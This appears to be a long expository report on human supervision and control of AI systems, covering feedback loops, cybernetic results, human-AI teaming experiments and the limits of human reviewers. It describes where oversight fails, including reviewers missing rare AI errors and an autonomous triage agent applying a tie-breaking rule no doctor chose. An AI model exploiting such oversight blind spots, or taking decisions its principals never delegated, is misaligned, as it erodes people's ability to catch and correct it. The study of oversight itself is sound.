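Restaurant owners would also change their behavior. Owners in South might notice that nobody inspects them and grow careless, while owners in North clean their kitchens. Inspectors might then find only four violations a round in North, but the record would still grow only there, so the software would keep sending inspectors to the cleaner district.

Researchers use the term "performative prediction" for a forecast that changes what it forecasts. In an example from Kolt and colleagues, buyers and sellers act on software's predictions of house prices, and the resulting prices feed the next round of predictions. People who label training data can also start a loop by handing the work to another AI model, so that a new model learns from an old one's mistakes. Companies adapt to supervision too. Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that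 firms may split up or relabel a product to stay out of a high-risk category without making it safer.

Several AI systems can also produce a result that nobody chose. Suppose one bookseller's software always charges 20% more than a rival, and the rival's software always charges 5% less than the first seller. Each full round of adjustments multiplies the price by 1.2 × 0.95, or 1.14, so after ten rounds a £20 book costs about £74. Both rules make sense by themselves and neither program has a bug, so an inspector who tested each program separately would pass them both. This is emergence, where the parts interact to produce a pattern that no part has alone. Paz concludes that harm can arise without a defective component or a wrong decision.

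Systems can also fail together because many products run on the same few foundation models. A flaw in one model can turn up in all the products built on it, so a second product may not be an independent check on the first. Kolt and colleagues also warn of cascades, in which one failure sets off others. Their clearest example is from power and internet networks, where a power cut can bring down internet connections, which can then cause further power cuts. They give good reasons to expect something similar among connected AI systems, but no measured case.

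### What a supervisor can see, and when

Control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots, gives a common description of these problems. Basir (2025), in *The Social Responsibility Stack*, applies it to AI in use. The state, x, covers the software's behaviour, its setting and the people who work with it. The supervisor makes an intervention, u, such as a new threshold. A disturbance, d, such as a new scanner, pushes on the system from outside. The supervisor sees only an observation, y, such as a monthly error report. In symbols:

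- next state: x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), d(t))
- observation: y(t) = g(x(t))

A supervisor can gradually learn the rule that takes a fixed machine from one state to the next. When software learns, that rule changes. An engineer can handle this by counting the software's current settings as part of the state, but the state then becomes very large and mostly hidden.

A state is observable if someone can work it out from the observations and interventions over time. In the inspection example, South's true rate is unobservable, because every possible rate produces the same record. To learn anything about South, the manager would need a different dispatch rule.

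Most observation is partial in a less extreme way. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes a bus company that cuts routes using data from its timetable app, which elderly passengers may seldom use. The data would then systematically underrepresent those passengers, and collecting more from the same app would only make the company more confident in the wrong answer.

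Delay lets errors grow between reviews. If the city reviews its dispatch rule every five rounds, the gap between the districts grows from 2 to 52 before the first review. Delay also leads to overcorrection. Suppose a head of radiology lowers the detector's threshold in March. The report she reads in April still covers February, so she thinks the change has failed and lowers the threshold again. By the time the reports reflect her changes, the worklist is full of false alarms.

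### Does a supervisor need a model of the system?

Writers on AI oversight often argue that systems that learn and adapt are harder to control, and cite two results from cybernetics, the mid-century study of control in machines and living things. The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby contributed to both results, which prove less than people sometimes claim.

Under Ashby's law of requisite variety (1956), a regulator can reduce the variety of outcomes by no more than its own variety. Variety is the number of states an observer can tell apart, usually expressed as a logarithm. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) gives the law as V(E′) ≥ V(E) − V(R), where V(E) is the variety of what needs regulating, V(R) is the variety of the regulator, and V(E′) is the variety left in the outcome. A supervisor who can only approve or reject has just 1 bit of variety. Even if she has four possible responses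 (2 bits), when 16 different things can go wrong (4 bits), at least 2 bits remain, so her best choices still leave at least four different outcomes instead of only the one she wants.

The formula assumes that one response to two different problems leads to two different outcomes. This assumption fails for an off switch that always leads to the same safe state. A supervisor can then stop a very complicated system with one button, but needs far more responses to keep it running well. An aircraft in flight, or a hospital that has planned its night rota around a tool, may have no such safe state.

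A regulator must also be able to use its variety in time, and be willing to use it. Chin and colleagues point out that a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year won't keep a room warm, however powerful the heater. They distinguish what a regulator can do from what it will do, and only the second counts for Ashby's law. A safety officer who has the authority to switch a tool off but would never dare to do so adds no variety. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) uses the law to argue against one-off audits of AI agents (systems that take many steps towards a goal with little instruction), because the agents keep producing new behaviour after the audit. The paper presents this as an application of the law, not a proof, which seems right.

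Ashby added that a regulator can do no better than its information channel allows. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tests this with AI judges, which are language models that grade other models' work. A grade from 1 to 5 can carry at most 2.32 bits, and the grades in the experiment carried 1.56. When the experimenters tried richer kinds of report, the results tracked the reports' accuracy rather than the number of bits. Partial information produced most of the improvement. The feedback loop's result was −0.120 when the judge saw none of an instruction's requirements, +0.042 when it saw 63% of them, and +0.048 when it saw them all. Human supervisors may likewise benefit more from accurate reports than from longer ones.

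The second result is the theorem in Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). In *Cognitive Superiority* (2026), Norlander applies a strong reading of the theorem to military command, arguing that a system that cannot adequately model its environment cannot regulate its own behaviour there. He applies this principle to commanders' mental models as well as to machines.

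In their abstract, Conant and Ashby limit the theorem to regulators that are "maximally both successful and simple", which is a narrower claim than their title makes. Roughly, the proof shows that the simplest of the best regulators always responds to the same state in the same way. A table that lists one response for each state would count as a "model" in this sense, even if nobody understood why it worked. A more complicated regulator might do equally well without being a model. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

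Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a more general but weaker replacement. They call an agent a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable joint states of agent and environment that the pair never leaves once inside. An observer can then interpret the agent's inner states as beliefs about the environment that the agent updates as new information arrives. But these beliefs may be trivial. A permanently locked door reliably keeps strangers out, yet the only belief an observer could attribute to it is that somebody may or may not be outside.

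Neither theorem, then, shows that a human supervisor must have a rich mental model of an AI system. Partial observation and delay are better reasons to think she needs a model. The manager in the inspection example can't learn the truth from the record without knowing that inspectors find violations only where they go, and the head of radiology needs to know that her report is two months old. Both pieces of knowledge are very small models of a sort. A supervisor needs to understand how the evidence reaches her and what her interventions will do, but she doesn't need to understand every calculation inside the software.

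### Can people only steer such systems?

Some researchers conclude that control is the wrong aim. In *Responsible governance of generative AI*, Janssen (2025) treats an organisation that uses generative AI as a complex adaptive system in which people, data, rules and software keep changing one another. He thinks that because nobody has the power to govern the whole system, governance should guide behaviour rather than try to control it. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz likewise wants regulators to treat each rule as an intervention, watch its effects and revise the rule accordingly. Paz also suggests testing rules in simulations first.

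Kolt and colleagues also argue that regulators should act on incomplete evidence, as governments do early in a pandemic. If harm spreads through connected systems, waiting multiplies the damage, while the burdens of early precautions usually just add up. This argument is much stronger for a trading program that thousands of firms use than for a bleeding detector in one hospital, because the trading program is more connected.

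A sceptic could reply that "complex adaptive system" is a loose metaphor that suits developers, because no company has to answer for harm that emerges from the whole system. This objection has some merit. Janssen counts people, algorithms and data all as "agents", a definition so broad that almost any office is a complex adaptive system. Paz admits that "complexity" often serves as a rhetorical label for difficulty or uncertainty. Janssen himself warns that nobody may take responsibility because nobody understands the whole system, and proposes joint accountability. That could work if each party has a definite job, but it could also spread the blame so widely that no one feels responsible.

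The label is most useful when it leads someone to a particular mechanism. Ensign and colleagues' model, for example, shows which step is faulty (adding findings to the record without regard to how often each place was visited) and how to repair it. That step was a design choice that can be changed. Either bookseller could likewise fix the pricing rules by adding a price ceiling. A developer who knows about such a loop and leaves it running can't fairly blame complexity.

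Part of the disagreement is about the word "control". Janssen associates it with a manager who issues commands as if operating a machine, and people clearly can't control a whole organisation or market that way. Chin and colleagues use the word for the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. In this sense, a delivery company controls its deliveries even though it only steers its drivers with routes and bonuses and doesn't drive the vehicles itself. Meaningful human control doesn't require anyone to predict every output. Steering is enough if it keeps the system responsive to the right reasons and someone who understands the system answers for the result. Calling it guidance doesn't help if the people steering can't tell whether their interventions work, as in the city that never inspects South.

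## Should people supervise AI or work with it as a team?

Tsamados and colleagues expect people to control foundation models more by working with them as a team than by supervising them, even though giving a machine a bigger part in the work would seem to reduce human control.

### The argument against supervision alone

Tsamados and colleagues find four weaknesses in supervisory control. Operators who fall out of the loop lose their skills, and organisations often respond by automating even more. A fixed division of tasks breaks down when conditions change. People too readily accept the output of a system that has performed well for a long time. Designers tend to concentrate on performance and neglect legal and moral risks. Managing these risks can conflict with performance, because an operator who doubts that an action is lawful may have to stop the whole system to find out.

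Foundation models make supervision even harder. They process data too quickly for a person to follow. They don't reliably detect which tasks they can't do, so they may not alert the operator when they need help. Their outputs vary, so the operator has no clear picture of normal behaviour to compare anomalies with. A screen that displayed everything relevant about a model's state would overwhelm the operator. People who feel that the machine is producing the outcome also tend to feel less responsible for it.

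Tsamados and colleagues conclude that supervision provides only negative control, meaning that people correct the system when something goes wrong. Under positive control, people help shape the system's behaviour throughout the task. A radiologist who uses a language model to draft reports exercises negative control if she reads each finished draft and fixes its mistakes. She exercises positive control if she tells the model which earlier scan to compare, asks it to list the doubtful findings, and settles those before it drafts the conclusion. By the time she signs, she has made the difficult judgements herself and knows where the report is weak.

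The contrast slightly understates the supervisor's role. Sheridan's supervisor also plans the task and teaches the machine, which shapes the work before anything goes wrong. In a team, people keep shaping the work during the task, and the machine helps, for instance by asking a question. That takes time, and a radiologist who discusses every draft with the machine might finish sooner by writing the report herself.

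### What has changed since 2024

Some of what Tsamados and colleagues wrote about models no longer holds. They listed a lack of reasoning and planning among the obstacles to teamwork, but models now plan and carry out long software tasks and prove new mathematical theorems. They also wrote that models depend heavily on people to prompt them and verify each output, but AI agents now take many steps between prompts. Their claim that models can't identify their own limits is partly out of date. Current models can express uncertainty, but they remain unpredictable and still give confident wrong answers, some models far more often than others.

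A model that can plan is a better candidate for a team, but if it needs few prompts, people have fewer natural opportunities to shape its work, so somebody has to create others deliberately.

### What a team needs

Tsamados and colleagues adapt four requirements for a team of people and machines from research on cooperative AI. One is a shared mental model, a common picture of the task, each member's role, and what each can and can't do. For a machine, "mental model" loosely means whatever representation of these things guides its behaviour. A hospital could test for a shared model by asking a radiologist which scans the software will hand back to her that night and comparing her answer with what the software does.

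The members also have to communicate in both directions. The software should report a malfunction, its confidence in a result or an action it is about to take, and the person should be able to tell it that priorities have changed. Commitment, the third requirement, means that a member can lock in a course of action so that others can plan around it. If the software then departs from that course, this is a sign of a fault or an attack. Finally, a team develops conventions through repeated work. For example, a radiologist who works with a drafting tool might routinely handle children's scans herself.

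*Coactive Design* (2014), by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, gives designers a more concrete method, based on how team members depend on one another. The designer breaks a job into steps and notes who can do each one and who could help. Each member must be observable (the others can see its relevant state), predictable (they can anticipate its actions well enough to rely on them) and directable (they can change what it does). If software measures a bleed and a radiologist checks the doubtful edges, she needs to see which edges are doubtful, know when the software will stop and wait for her, and be able to redraw the outline. The software needs to detect her changes and use the new outline.

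Roles in a team also change as conditions do, and some researchers let the machine decide when to change them by measuring the operator. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) discusses drone swarms that estimate an operator's workload from brain activity, heart rate and eye movements, and take over tasks when the operator seems overloaded. Longo warns that operators may not learn why a task has moved, so the machine can observe them far better than they can observe it. Operators may also lose their judgement if the swarm regularly takes the hard cases, and an employer could later use the measurements to rank staff.

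A person who can't predict a foundation model well enough to supervise it will also struggle to rely on it as a partner. Tsamados and colleagues partly concede this when they call shared representations arguably the hardest requirement for foundation models to meet. Working closely with a model may help people predict what it will do, but this needs testing, and an update to the model could make what they have learned out of date.

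### One task under three patterns

A team design pattern is a reusable description of how people and machines divide a job, when they hand tasks over and what information they exchange. It also lists the pattern's requirements, advantages and drawbacks. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) applies three patterns to hospital triage in a pandemic. A doctor and a software agent must send each patient to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home, and there aren't enough beds.

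| Pattern | Before patients arrive | When a patient arrives | When two patients tie for the last bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The agent learns from other people's choices | The agent advises and the doctor decides | The doctor decides |
| Divided work | The doctor answers questions about priorities | The agent decides, unless the doctor takes the patient over | The agent hands both patients to the doctor |
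| Autonomous agent | The doctor answers the same questions | The agent decides, and the doctor can only watch | The agent gives the bed to the first patient |

In the second and third patterns, the agent gives each patient a score of 3 for severe symptoms, 2 for average symptoms or 1 for mild symptoms. It then adds or subtracts 0.25 for each priority the doctor has stated on age, profession, gender and family. Patients who score 2.5 or more go to intensive care, those who score at least 1.5 but less than 2.5 go to the ward, and the rest go home.

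Suppose the doctor has given priority to people under 60 and to medical workers, and has no preference on gender or family. A 45-year-old teacher and a 70-year-old nurse both arrive with severe symptoms, and only one intensive-care bed is free. The teacher scores 3 + 0.25 − 0.25 = 3, and the nurse scores 3 − 0.25 + 0.25 = 3. With the advice pattern, the doctor chooses between them after seeing the agent's suggestion. With divided work, the agent detects the tie and passes both patients to her. The autonomous agent gives the bed to whoever comes first, a rule the doctor never chose because the questionnaire didn't ask about ties.

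The divided-work agent also identifies a dilemma only when scores are tied. If the doctor had expressed no preference about medical workers, the teacher would score 3.25 and the nurse 2.75, so the agent would decide by itself, even though many doctors would still find the choice hard.

### What happened when people tried it

Tsamados and colleagues admit that research on teaming has focused mostly on improving performance and less on control. They cite a review by O'Neill and colleagues of 76 experiments, which found that researchers had worked mainly in laboratories, with simulations and computer games. Realistic trials with foundation models are expensive, and researchers have no clear measures of whether a team behaves lawfully. An organisation must also first decide how much risk it will accept, and it may find that no arrangement makes an unpredictable model safe enough for some tasks.

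*Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) reports a laboratory experiment in which crews of three flew a simulated drone and photographed targets. The pilot was software in some crews, a novice in others and a skilled experimenter in the rest. Crews with the software pilot did as well on the mission overall as crews with a novice, but they dealt with targets less efficiently. Crews with the experimenter did best.

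Van der Waa and colleagues asked seven Dutch health professionals to think aloud while triaging simulated patients, first alone and then under the three patterns. The professionals felt most in control, and most responsible for the patients, when the agent only advised. Yet many changed their decision when the advice differed from it. One explained that "all those other doctors probably know best", although the advice came from the choices of ten non-experts.

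When the seven participants divided the work with the agent, they valued being able to overrule it, but most found it hard to keep track of events. Each bed the agent filled was one they could no longer use, so they felt they had to watch its patients as well as their own. All seven disliked working with the autonomous agent, and one said, "I do not feel part of a team". The participants felt little responsibility for the agent's decisions, even though it was following priorities they had given it.

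Seven interviews can't show how common these reactions are. Everyone also met the autonomous agent last and couldn't overrule it, so they may have objected mainly to the lack of a veto. The one professional who favoured that pattern did so only on condition that people could overrule the agent.

*Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* (Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger version with 21 people from outside medicine, who worked in each of the three patterns in random order. A medical expert judged which triage decisions complied with the guidelines. Compliance was highest with divided work, followed by advice. The autonomous agent did not do significantly better than people working alone, although its designers had programmed the guidelines into it. More of the simulated patients survived with advice or divided work than with the autonomous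 agent.

These results favour mixed arrangements, but they are weaker evidence about control. According to the abstract, participants could "exercise more control" with advice or divided work, yet their ratings of control did not differ significantly between conditions. Van den Bosch and colleagues also acknowledge that a team can follow guidelines without anyone controlling it. They found no relationship between the triage decisions and the participants' stated values, even when participants decided alone, and they suspect that their questionnaire failed to capture what people cared about. Such a failure is a serious problem for an autonomous agent, whose only information about the person's values comes from the questionnaire.

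The advice pattern also has a weakness, because people can make every decision and feel in charge while the agent's errors still affect the result. In a similar triage experiment, *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents*, participants who received unexplained advice from a biased agent did not correct for its bias.

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, studied how an agent should divide the work. Their 72 participants worked with two simulated firefighting robots. Before each decision, the robot predicted how morally sensitive people would find it, from 0 to 6, and passed it to the participant if the score was above a threshold. Suppose the decision is whether to send firefighters in for a victim who is far from the source of the fire, in a building hotter than the safety limit. If the building can burn for another R minutes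 before it collapses, the score is:

M = 6.47 − 0.05R

With 40 minutes left, M was 4.47. The robot with a threshold of 3.5 would pass this decision to the participant, while the robot with a threshold of 5.0 would make it alone. The participant could overrule either robot's choice of who should decide.

Overall, the first robot passed 71% of decisions to participants and the second passed 19%. Participants thought the two were about equally capable, but they placed more moral trust in the first and overruled its allocations less often. They also scored higher with it on a combined measure of meaningful human control. That measure takes the lowest of several scores, which was most often the score for the participant's understanding of the robot.

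Only 53% of the participants noticed that one robot left them most of the decisions and the other very few. Designers evidently can't assume that people will develop a shared understanding of roles just by doing the work, at least in sessions of about 15 minutes. The robot could keep a running count on the screen of who had decided what.

Overlapping groups of Dutch researchers ran the triage and firefighting studies, using agents that followed simple rules. The studies therefore can't show whether discussing the division of work with a foundation model would help people understand that division better or just make the model more persuasive.

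### Is an AI a team-mate?

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman thinks the word "team-mate" misleads designers. In *Human-Centered AI* (2022), he argues that designers who try to imitate a human colleague neglect what computers do differently. He thinks they should build powerful tools for people to direct. He also rejects the assumption, which the ten levels of automation encourage, that more automation must mean less human control. A digital camera, for example, sets focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer still chooses the subject and the moment.

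Critics of the term "team-mate" for machines have three main worries. People normally assume that a team-mate shares their aims, so the term may lead them to trust a machine more than its record justifies. It may also blur authority, because a human team-mate has some standing to object to an order, and an operator may hesitate to overrule a machine that seems to have the same standing. Finally, teams share blame as well as credit, but software can't bear blame, so nobody bears any share that people assign to it.

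Defenders of teaming can reply that most teams have a leader. Van Diggelen (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, wants AI systems to behave as team-mates but insists that people make every moral decision. He argues that a supervisor's job of acting as a failsafe is dull and time-consuming, whereas a system designed as a team-mate can actively manage its side of the collaboration. On trust, Tsamados and colleagues reply that a team with established conventions is less likely to rely too much on a machine, because its members have learned what to expect.

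The experiments partly support both sides. Van der Waa and colleagues found that professionals felt responsible for their own decisions but not for the agent's, which supports the worry about shared responsibility. But they felt least responsible when they only watched, so returning to pure supervision would not solve the problem. Neither the triage experiments nor the firefighting one compared the same system under the names "team-mate" and "tool", so they do not measure how much harm the word "team-mate" itself does.

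A designer could also meet all the requirements of coactive design and call the result a tool, since good tools are observable, predictable and directable. The deeper disagreement is about initiative, specifically whether the machine should decide who makes each choice. The firefighting robot does this, while Shneiderman's camera never decides whether the photographer or the software should take the next picture. Giving the robot this role is useful when a person has too much to do, but risky when the robot misjudges which decisions the person would want to make.

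### Who supervises the team?

Someone has to decide when a machine takes the initiative. Verhagen and colleagues chose their robots' thresholds after asking people how comfortable they would be with a robot making various decisions. Comfort turned negative at a score of about 4.2, so they set one threshold below that point and one above it. This choice, which neither the robot nor the participant made, largely determined whether participants received most of the decisions or a small minority. In a real fire service, a senior officer would have to choose the threshold, check the results and change it if necessary. That officer would be supervising the team, much as Sheridan described.

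Van Diggelen's "mixed control" pattern shows why some supervision also remains inside the team. The machine does the tasks that raise no moral questions, and the person takes over when they notice that a moral decision has come up. The person therefore has to keep watching, which brings back part of the dull job that teaming was meant to remove. The triage and firefighting agents detect moral decisions themselves, which frees the person to work on something else. But the person may then never hear of a dilemma that the agent fails to recognise. Someone outside the team could look for such misses by reviewing a sample of the decisions that the agent did not hand over.

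An outsider is also better placed to notice when a team's conventions have gone wrong. If a radiologist and her drafting tool routinely pass quickly over one kind of scan, this will feel normal to her, and smooth cooperation will make the habit harder to see. Longo's suggested division of duties for drone swarms puts people at several levels for a similar reason. The operator interprets what the swarm reports and overrides it when necessary. The mission commander sets the objectives and the acceptable risk, and authorises the deployment. The organisation provides training and evaluates how the arrangement works.

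The value of teaming inside that structure depends on the task. A bleeding detector with one fixed role leaves little to negotiate, so good supervision may be enough. When a model drafts a plan over an afternoon, people have time to shape its work and would waste that chance by correcting it only at the end. When a machine must act faster than anyone can respond, as in missile defence, neither supervision nor teaming works at the moment of action, so people have to rely on the limits they set beforehand and on reviewing what the machine did.

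## How well do people catch and correct an AI's mistakes?

Supervising an AI and working alongside it both depend on someone noticing when it is wrong. On average, people perform better with an AI's help than without it, but often worse than the AI would alone. Wrong advice can also make them perform worse than they would have without help.

### Why people miss errors

People find it hard to keep watching for something that rarely happens. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer tick round a blank clock face and report the occasional double jump. They missed more double jumps after the first half hour, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Someone who reviews the output of a good AI has a similar job, because nearly all of it is fine.

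Lisanne Bainbridge, another psychologist, argued in 1983 that automation creates these monitoring jobs and then makes them harder. Designers see people as unreliable, so they automate what they can and leave people to monitor the machine and do the tasks that can't be automated. People who stop doing the work by hand gradually lose the skill they will need when the machine fails. Bainbridge called these the ironies of automation. Another irony is that a system that almost never needs its operator may need a very well-trained one, since she gets so little practice. If she has also lost track of what the system is doing, she will be slower to respond when it fails.

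Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, or to miss what the machine does not flag. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) separates the resulting errors into two kinds. A radiologist makes an error of commission if she reports a bleed because the software wrongly flagged one. She makes an error of omission if she skims an unflagged scan and misses a bleed she would have found without the software.

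*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review in which Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained complacency and automation bias as problems of attention. People doing several tasks give less attention to a machine that usually works, and they skip independent checks most often when busy. This is partly sensible, because a radiologist who checked every scan as if she had no software would save no time by using it.

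The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did a simple data-labelling task with suggestions from an AI. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, or when they already thought well of AI.

Seeing the machine fail can restore attention, though perhaps not for long. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people oversaw an AI agent whose work sometimes contained silent defects. Participants fixed 12 of 24 defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came between the visible failure and the defect. These numbers are small. Participants also often felt highly confident after missing a defect, so reviewers' own assessments are a poor measure of how well they are doing.

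### What review does to 1,000 outputs

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs and 20 of them are wrong. A reviewer catches 60% of the errors and wrongly overrides 5% of the correct outputs. She fixes 12 errors and leaves 8, but she also spoils 49 of the 980 correct outputs. Her review therefore raises the number of wrong outputs from 20 to 57.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements from imperfect evidence, gives names to the parts of this sum. An error she catches is a hit and one she overlooks is a miss. A correct output that she overrides is a false alarm, and one that she leaves alone is a correct rejection. If p is the AI's error rate, H the reviewer's hit rate and F her false-alarm rate, review reduces the number of wrong outputs only when:

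p × H > (1 − p) × F

Equivalently, p must exceed F / (H + F). For this reviewer, the break-even error rate is 0.05 / 0.65, or about 7.7%. The table assumes that she always replaces a wrong output with a right one and overriding a correct output always makes it wrong.

| Errors in 1,000 outputs | Errors left after review | Correct outputs spoiled | Wrong outputs after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 49 | 57 |
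| 40 | 16 | 48 | 64 |
| 80 | 32 | 46 | 78 |
| 200 | 80 | 40 | 120 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. If an update cut the AI's error rate from 8% to 2%, her reviewing would go from slightly useful to harmful without any change in how she does it.

Some errors usually do more harm than others, which a simple count ignores. With 20 errors, the reviewer prevents 12 and causes 49, so her work does more good than harm if a missed error does more than about four times as much damage as a needless override. A missed brain bleed does far more damage than that if a false alarm only means a few more minutes with the scan. The difference might be too small at a bank, where a needless override can mean turning down a creditworthy customer. The harm also depends on what the reviewer may do when she doubts an output. If she sends it to a colleague instead of overruling it herself, most of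 the 49 false alarms take up time but do no other harm.

Two different things determine her hit and false-alarm rates. Sensitivity is how well she can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and the threshold, or criterion, is how much evidence she wants before she calls something wrong. The usual measures are:

- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- threshold: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. For H = 0.60 and F = 0.05, d′ is about 1.9 and c is about 0.7. A reviewer who guessed would have a d′ of zero. A positive c means the reviewer leans towards leaving outputs alone.

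With the same sensitivity, she could catch 18 of the 20 errors by lowering her threshold, but she would then override about 264 correct outputs. If she raised it to the level that leaves the fewest wrong outputs after her review, she would catch about 3 errors and override about 1 correct output. Telling her to be more careful or to trust the system more helps little when errors are this rare. She would need to get better at distinguishing correct outputs from wrong ones, through more information, more time or a second test.

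*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for the best threshold. In simplified form:

β* = (1 − p)/p × (loss from a needless override) / (loss from a missed error)

The reviewer should override an output only if what she sees is at least β* times as likely when the output is wrong as when it is right. If 2% of outputs are wrong and a missed error is as bad as a needless override, β* is 49. The reviewer who catches 60% of errors and wrongly overrides 5% of correct outputs overrides once that ratio reaches about 3.75, which would be right if a missed error were about 13 times as bad as a needless override.

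The formula also suggests that some apparent complacency may be reasonable. As errors become rarer, the best threshold rises, so someone who has just seen 500 correct outputs has some reason to want stronger evidence before she overrides the next. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) applies this framework to the vigilance decrement, the fall in detections over a shift. The fall may mean that a reviewer can no longer tell errors from correct outputs, or that she has become more reluctant to report errors. A break might help with the first problem, while the second may need different instructions.

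Employers who count only the errors a reviewer catches will give the highest score to someone who overrides every AI decision. False alarms can also do serious harm. In Benk's (2026) example, an analyst with a low threshold for confirming suspects risks more false accusations even if overall accuracy remains high.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, extend the analysis to unfair outputs and point out that someone must first choose a standard of fairness. The choice affects what a reviewer can detect. A reviewer at a bank can compare two files if the standard is that similar applicants get the same answer. But if the standard is equal approval rates for two groups, no single refusal can show her a violation, however good she is at detecting unfairness.

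### When people and AI do better together

The largest summaries of experiments measure how well people perform with an AI, which is broader than catching its errors. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores.

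| People with AI, compared with | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, in decision tasks | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, in creation tasks | +0.19 |
| The better of the two, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where AI was better alone | −0.54 |

So the AI helped people, but on average an organisation that cared only about the measured score would have done better to let whichever was stronger, the person or the AI, work alone. Combining the two looked more promising for creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, than for choosing among fixed options. The gain in creation tasks was based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

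The last two rows may matter most for oversight. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate them with experiments by Cabrera and others that used the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate. People detecting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, four points below the AI alone. People identifying birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In signal-detection terms, the people identifying birds had enough sensitivity to the AI's errors for their overrides to improve accuracy.

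These systems are old by December 2026 standards. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss in studies from 2022 and 2023 alone, which left open the possibility that the problem was fading.

This loss doesn't seem to have faded. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the results, from 54 experiments, bear on the second comparison, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself. Removing outlying experiments reduced the loss to −0.20.

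AI agents searched for these papers, read them and extracted the numbers. Humans audited 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI model agreed with 83% of the decisions about which full papers to include. The exact figures are therefore somewhat uncertain, though the pattern matches the 2024 analysis.

The 2026 results were better when people and AI divided the work into separate sub-tasks, which fits the triage experiments on teaming. This is only an association, since no one assigned the experiments to one arrangement or the other.

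Individual trials with doctors show a similar gap. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 trial in which doctors did better with an AI's first or second opinion than with conventional resources, but did not clearly beat the AI alone.

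Combining judgements that people and AI make separately can produce better answers than either produces alone. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups were the most accurate because people and AI made different mistakes, which cancelled out. A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first judges less independently.

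### What happens when the AI is wrong

Average accuracy doesn't show how well people do when the AI is wrong, which is when oversight is needed. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for suspicion of cancer, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were right; 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

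Experience helped the radiologists catch the AI's mistakes, but not nearly enough. The experiment didn't compare bad advice with no advice, so part of the gap between their performance with good and bad advice comes from losing the help of a correct suggestion. The AI was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, a much higher error rate than that of AIs in clinical use.

A smaller study tested errors of omission and did include an unaided reading. Ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts while a device tracked their eyes. On cancers that the AI failed to flag, the median reader's detection rate was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The absence of a prompt apparently led readers to look less carefully.

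Training may not protect people from an AI's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3%, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. Since every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

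Pathologists in another experiment kept their own judgement more often. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), they estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across the 25% cut-off to agree with the AI, correcting a mistake 29 times and abandoning a correct judgement 38 times. Time pressure did not make such reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

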